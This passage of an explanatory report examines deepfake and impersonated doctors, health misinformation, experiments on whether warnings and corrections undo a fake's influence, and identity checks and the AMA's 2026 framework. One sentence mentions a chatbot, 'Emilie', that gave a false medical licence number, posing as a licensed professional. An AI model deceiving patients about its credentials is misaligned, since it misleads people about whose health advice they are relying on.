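These are percentages of doctors, and the share of patients involved could be far smaller. Suppose, hypothetically, that a doctor has 4,000 appointments a year and one in 200 ends in an argument over something the patient saw online. That would be 20 arguments a year, which might feel frequent because doctors remember them. Doctors may also be quicker to blame misinformation now that medical bodies talk about it so much, which could explain some of the rise from 57% to 65%.

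In a survey, 97% of Canadian doctors had stepped in to prevent harm, or deal with the consequences, after a patient followed false health information from the internet (Hospital News, *Doctors report false health information, lack of health data sharing*). The survey covered 645 physicians between 6 and 13 April 2026 (CP24, *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds*, 2026). Doctors with only one such patient count towards the 97%, so the figure can't show whether these cases are common or becoming more common.

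Doctors see patients acting on their beliefs, which opinion polls miss. Many of these patients have evidently followed bad advice and then come to a clinic, so they still trust doctors enough to ask for help. Patients who have given up on doctors altogether don't appear in these reports. The reports also cover medical misinformation in general, not deepfakes in particular. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that doctors named social media as the biggest contributor to the problem, ahead of patients' use of AI chatbots. Social media includes fake doctors, but also influencers, politicians and worried relatives.

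### People who have no doctor to ask

Shaw's patients could check the video with a phone call, but many of the people who depend most on online advice don't have anyone to call. In May 2026, 42% of Americans who use social media for health information told KFF that one reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't afford to see one, including 17% who called it a major reason. Using social media this way is more common among younger, Black, Hispanic and lower-income adults. Only 36% of social media users told KFF that they check what they have seen with a doctor at least most of the time.

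In the same KFF survey, adults without a provider they trust to answer their questions were also more likely to believe false claims than those with one. Among those without one, 39% thought a false claim about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was definitely or probably true. A good doctor may correct false beliefs, but people who hold them may also fall out with their doctors or avoid finding one. As with exposure and cynicism, it is unclear which causes which.

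White adults and college graduates are more likely than others to trust their own doctor, and KFF suggests that this may reflect access to care. If so, some of the low trust in polls comes from months-long waits, high costs or seeing a different clinician each time. Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told CP24 that people who can't get care in time will go online for health information. In the Edelman survey, 35% of people use AI to manage their health, and 68% of that group use it when they can't reach a professional.

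News about fake doctors could do the most harm to people without a regular doctor, since many of them have no other doctor to turn to. A drop in trust within this group would be hard to detect in national polls. If one adult in seven had no regular doctor and trust in doctors fell by ten points in that group alone, the national figure would drop by about 1.4 points, well within the margin of error of a typical poll.

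## Can corrections and identity checks protect trust in real experts?

People who have no doctor to phone depend on the corrections they see on a screen. After a fake like the one of Jonathan Shaw, a good correction should restore viewers' belief that metformin works, stop them from thinking of Shaw as a rude man who sells supplements, and leave them no more doubtful of the next genuine video about diabetes. A correction can easily do one of these without the others. For example, "That video is fake" may clear Shaw without easing the worry about metformin, while "don't trust doctors on Facebook" may ease that worry but also lead viewers to ignore real doctors there.

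### Knowing that a video is fake and believing it anyway

False content often still affects people's beliefs after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call continued influence. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol tested for this effect in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first, in November 2022, 175 Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official, that seemed to have been filmed secretly in a bar. For 75 of them, the video was a deepfake in which he admitted taking a bribe, and a warning beforehand told them it was fake. The other 100 watched a genuine recording of an actor, with slot machine noises covering the confession.

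Participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant "impossible to say". The warned viewers averaged 0.87, and people who couldn't hear the confession averaged −0.40. Some warned viewers may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who agreed that the video was a deepfake. They also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them thought Carter was guilty because of what he appeared to say in it.

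The second experiment, with 275 people, added a genuine confession and tried each warning on both versions.

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty (−3 to 3) | The video is a deepfake (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Genuine | "Deepfakes exist" | 1.49 | −0.18 |
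| Genuine | "This video is a deepfake" (false) | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Genuine, confession drowned out | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |

(The warnings are in shortened form.)

Without a warning, the deepfake raised belief in Carter's guilt by 2.43 points over the version with no audible confession. With the specific warning, it still raised belief by 0.91 points, a little over a third of the original effect. The false warning on the genuine recording also reduced belief somewhat, so a platform that wrongly flags a real cardiologist's video could weaken belief in sound advice. However, each group had only 34 to 48 people, and the third experiment gave a milder result.

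In that experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. When the confession was a deepfake, a warning cut the share who believed it because of the video from 87.5% to 56.0%. When the confession was genuine, a false warning hardly changed the share, which was 78.9% with the warning and 83.3% without it.

Participants knew almost nothing about Carter apart from what the video showed, and they may have judged Carter as a film audience judges a character, by what happens on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Labeling a confession fake also doesn't establish innocence, since somebody could fake a guilty man's confession. Viewers of the fake Shaw video can learn from other sources whether metformin works, so a correction there can give them more information than a label does.

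Emily Spearing, Clark, Lewandowsky and two colleagues followed this up with two experiments, each on 1,250 British adults. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfake witness names a fictional politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. Viewers who had been warned still thought the politician guiltier than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, which featured the supposed GP, a warning combined with an attack on her reputation removed only about half of the effect she had as a respected GP without a warning.

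Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in people's account of events, such as who was driving, and that people would rather fill it with a discredited story than leave it open. If so, corrections about cloned doctors have an advantage, because they can fill the gap by explaining that somebody made the video to sell another product. Spearing and colleagues propose testing whether warnings work better when they give the faker's motive, or when they show that the fake contradicts what the person has said before. Shaw could give the motive and also point out that he prescribes metformin.

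The warning also lowered people's trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness. Distrust of the fake may have spilled over slightly to the material around it, but some doubt was reasonable because the narrator was vouching for a woman in a faked video. Participants saw only that one video, so the experiment can't show whether they would have doubted a genuine one afterwards.

### Clearing the person in the video

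A fact-check can persuade people that a video is fake without restoring the reputation of the person in it. Michael Hameleers' team gave some viewers of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. Petrova reports that it made them even less likely to believe the footage but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, which mostly recovered within the week anyway. Carter's reputation also suffered among viewers who had been warned. In the first Bristol experiment, they rated his unsuitability for public office at 1.45, compared with 0.13 among people who hadn't heard the confession. However, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) reports that journalists' fact-checks can reduce the harm political deepfakes do.

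Corrections often work better when they also discredit the source of the false claim, according to earlier experiments reviewed in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, an advance warning about AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, and combining the warning with a later correction lowered it more.

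Lowering trust in the source is reasonable when the source is an AI system. When a fake copies a real expert, the apparent source is the victim, so discrediting the source could further damage trust in that expert. The correction has to discredit the seller instead, which is difficult because sellers are often anonymous. A headline such as "Supplement firm's advert copies diabetes doctor" seems safer than "Don't believe this doctor's video", but it needs evidence about who made the advert. Wellness Nest, for example, denied any link to the accounts that impersonated David Taylor-Robinson.

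### Who should issue the correction

In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 adults in China the false claim that pregnant women shouldn't have the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The correction named its source as China's National Health Commission or the chatbot DeepSeek, or gave no source. One-sided corrections gave only the evidence that the vaccine is safe, while two-sided corrections acknowledged people's worries before answering them.

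Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the correctness of the claim that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine. Those who read the health authority's correction scored 0.41 points higher than those who read the chatbot's and 0.31 higher than those whose correction had no named source. The chatbot's correction did no better than the one with no named source. Participants averaged 5.65 after two-sided corrections and 5.34 after one-sided ones, and this gap didn't differ significantly between sources. The source and the style of the correction each explained only about 2% of the variation in belief.

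Xu and colleagues had no group that read the false claim without a correction, so they can show which corrections worked better but can't show that any of them worked. Still, the two-sided style is easy to copy. Someone correcting the fake Shaw video could begin by admitting that metformin upsets some people's stomachs.

A government's name may help less in other countries, such as the US. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance From AMA Than CDC* describes a survey of 1,006 US adults in November 2025, days after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page to cast doubt on the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism. If the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA) disagreed about a vaccine's safety, 35% said they would accept the AMA's advice and 16% the CDC's. Another 48% chose neither or weren't sure. The AMA led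 among Democrats, Republicans and independents, but adults under 30 were about evenly split. The survey asked about a hypothetical disagreement and didn't test corrections, but it suggests that American doctors' organisations would be better placed than the government to vouch for a doctor who has been impersonated.

Evidence is mixed on whether corrections need to come from a medical professional. In an August 2022 experiment, 873 people watched TikTok videos claiming that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, then videos correcting them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Should Experts or Laypeople Debunk Misinformation on TikTok* reports that the corrections largely worked whoever made them, although videos by medical professionals tended to attract more likes, comments and shares. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, cites evidence that experts correct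 misconceptions better than non-experts. Both findings could be right if the expert's advantage is as small as the health authority's was in China, since an experiment with 873 people could miss it.

In neither the Chinese nor the TikTok experiment did the corrector have to clear anybody's name, which the next table makes plain.

| Experiments | False claim | Copied person | Genuine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
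| Clark and Lewandowsky | Whether the confession was true | Fitness for public office | A genuine video with a false warning |
| Spearing and colleagues | Who drove the car | Reliability of the witness's account | The narrator who introduced the witness |
| Hameleers' team, in Petrova's account | Whether the video was believable | Opinion of the politician | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Safety of the vaccine | Nobody copied | Credibility of the corrector |
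| TikTok corrections, in the Institute for Public Relations' account | Vaccines and infertility | Nobody copied | Not reported |

The right-hand column has the least evidence, although spillover would appear there. This gap matters because *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that fact-checks were among the measures that raised doubt about accurate information. Researchers could fill the gap by correcting a fake doctor's video and then asking people to judge a genuine video by a different doctor.

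### When the corrector could be fake too

If Shaw posts a clip saying that he never criticised metformin, a suspicious viewer has no obvious way to tell which clip is real. His denial is still useful evidence that the first clip was fake, as long as false denials are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the viewer thinks the first clip is as likely to be fake as genuine. If it's fake, there is a 60% chance that Shaw will post a denial. If it's genuine, there is a 2% chance of a false denial, either because somebody faked one or because Shaw is lying. A viewer who sees a denial should then be about 97% sure that the first clip was fake. If the chance of a false denial were 20%, the viewer should be only 75% sure.

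Sellers have a motive to fake some corrections, because they want viewers to ignore real doctors who warn against their products. Franziska Marquart of the University of Copenhagen tested something close to this by attaching false accusations to an authentic video. Among the 788 people who completed both rounds of the experiment, an accusation of misinformation or disinformation lowered the video's credibility, and the effect lasted three days. Viewers found an accusation of "misinformation" more believable than the harsher "disinformation". Their views on the policy in the video didn't change. An attacker could make such an accusation without AI by commenting that a real doctor's video is a deepfake.

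Corrections are harder to fake when they come through a channel the faker doesn't control, such as the hospital's website or the patient's next appointment. The source may also affect whether people take a warning seriously. In the first Bristol experiment, the warning seemed to come from the social media platform. Of the 52 people who agreed that the Carter video was fake, 32 pointed to something in the video and 22 mentioned the warning. As fakes lose their visible flaws, people will have to rely more on warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest comparing warnings from platforms, fact-checkers, the police and governments.

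### What each identity check proves

An identity check tests whether the expert exists and really made the recording, not whether the advice is good. Even an imperfect check can restore much of the reliability lost to impostors, but common checks test different things.

Medical regulators in many countries publish a register that anyone can search by name or licence number. A match proves that somebody of that name is allowed to practise, but not that the person on the screen is that doctor, and a register that lists only names and numbers has no photo to compare. A search should have exposed the chatbot "Emilie", which gave a false licence number, but it would not expose a clone of Shaw. "Dr Alejandro Gómez" might also pass, because real doctors may share such a common name. A search can also make a real expert look like a fraud, since many medical scientists have never held a licence to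 practise.

Unlike checking a register, phoning the clinic can confirm whether Shaw made the video, because he would know. The caller needs to find the number independently, since a scammer can put their own number under the clip. The receptionist may not have heard about the fake yet.

The bigger problem with checking by phone is the time it takes. If one in a hundred views of the "thermometer leg" clip had led to a five-minute call, staff at Taylor-Robinson's university would have spent about 300 hours on the phone. A notice on the university's website could replace those calls, provided people looked for it.

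A badge on a social media account proves that the account holder met the platform's conditions. These may include a check of identity documents, but X has sold its blue tick to subscribers since 2022. At best, a badge links an account to a person, and it doesn't carry over when somebody copies a video to another account. A missing badge is little help in judging videos of a doctor like Taylor-Robinson, who had no TikTok account. Badges also depend on the platform's judgement, and TikTok at first said it found no violation in the fakes of him.

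Signed provenance data attaches the evidence to the recording. The best-known system, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the industry group C2PA. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash with a record of how the file was made and signs both with a secret key. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If both checks succeed, the file hasn't changed since whoever held the key signed it. If a hospital signs Shaw's videos, a seller can't change what he says in them and keep the signature valid.

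A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true, and someone could use a camera that signs its footage to film a deepfake playing on a screen. More often, the signature is missing. Many genuine videos never had one, and some platforms strip it out when they process an upload. A screen recording loses it too.

Genuine doctors who don't sign their videos become harder to trust as more of their colleagues sign. On the invented platform with 60 genuine videos and 40 fakes, real doctors are right 90% of the time and impostors 20%. If fakers can't get signatures and doctors sign only 3 of the 60 genuine videos, the unsigned videos are right 61% of the time. That is barely below the platform's overall 62%, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature. If doctors sign 54 of the 60, the unsigned videos are right only 29% of the time, and a careful viewer would ignore them, including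 the six from genuine doctors. Those six doctors may work for small clinics without the equipment to sign, and they would lose their audience because other doctors had adopted a good security measure.

### Whether people would use the checks

These checks can help only people who use them, and KFF's survey suggests that most social media users don't usually check what they see there with a doctor.

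*Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, an experiment by Jiyoung Lee and Hameleers, suggests that a fake doctor can mislead people who think of themselves as careful. The fictional "Dr. Sarah Jones" of the World Health Organization falsely claimed that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. A deepfake of the claim misled people more than text did.

Participants also rated how hard they try to be accurate about health, for example by consulting several sources. Among those with high ratings, the deepfake produced much more false belief than the text (3.41 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale). Among those with low ratings, it made almost no difference (2.80 against 2.74). The people most likely to look up Dr. Jones were therefore the ones her video misled most. The difference in the deepfake's effect between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p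 = 0.04), and the researchers made the deepfake with 2021 technology.

Verification could raise or lower trust. A badge or signature might reassure viewers about a doctor who has one but make them doubt a doctor who doesn't. Inviting viewers to "check that this doctor is real" could also lower trust by making them more aware that some doctors aren't. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats verification and provenance as complementary safeguards but describes the evidence from real-world and long-term use as limited. Researchers could test these effects by adding a verification link to a random half of a genuine doctor's videos, then asking viewers how much they trust that doctor and another doctor with no link.

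### The American Medical Association's framework

The AMA's 2026 framework would move much of this work from patients and doctors to companies and lawmakers. Henry's *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem* sets out its seven principles. A physician's name, image, voice and digital copies would become protected. Anyone who wanted to use them in AI content would need consent for a specific use, audience, purpose and duration, and the physician could later withdraw that consent. Using a physician's identity in AI content without consent would legally be a deceptive practice if the content conveyed a false endorsement and was likely to mislead a reasonable patient.

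AI content that shows a physician would need a plain label and a digital watermark, and patients would have to be told before an interaction begins that the health professional is AI-generated. Platforms, hospitals and AI vendors would share responsibility for preventing fakes and removing them quickly. They would also have to log how the content was made and spread, and handle complaints within set deadlines. Physicians would not have to monitor for fakes of themselves.

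The case for faster removal is the clearest. Taylor-Robinson waited six weeks for removal, while a copyright complaint got the fake Shaw taken down in two or three hours. Labels would do less against fraud, because a seller already breaking the law has no reason to add one, and the Bristol experiments suggest that even a labelled fake keeps some of its influence. The consent rules can't protect anyone from an invented expert, because no real person's identity is being used. The AMA's proposal to bar AI-generated content from using health professionals' titles would cover that case.

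According to Narang, the AMA wants the framework to lead to binding law. It supports the removal duties in the Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images shared without consent, and the passage of the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. It has also welcomed laws in California (AB 489), Oregon (HB 2748) and Nebraska (the Conversational AI Safety Act), though it would prefer federal rules for consistency. The state laws target companies whose chatbots practise medicine or pose as human professionals, so they fit a case like Emilie's much better than Shaw's, where the fake was a video advertisement.

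The AMA presents these rules as a way to preserve trust, but neither Narang nor Henry cites a measurement of how any of them would affect it. Researchers could compare patients' trust in states with and without such laws, as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared districts in Pakistan. They would first need to know whether the laws had reduced the number of fakes people see, and the existing counts of fake doctors aren't broken down by state.
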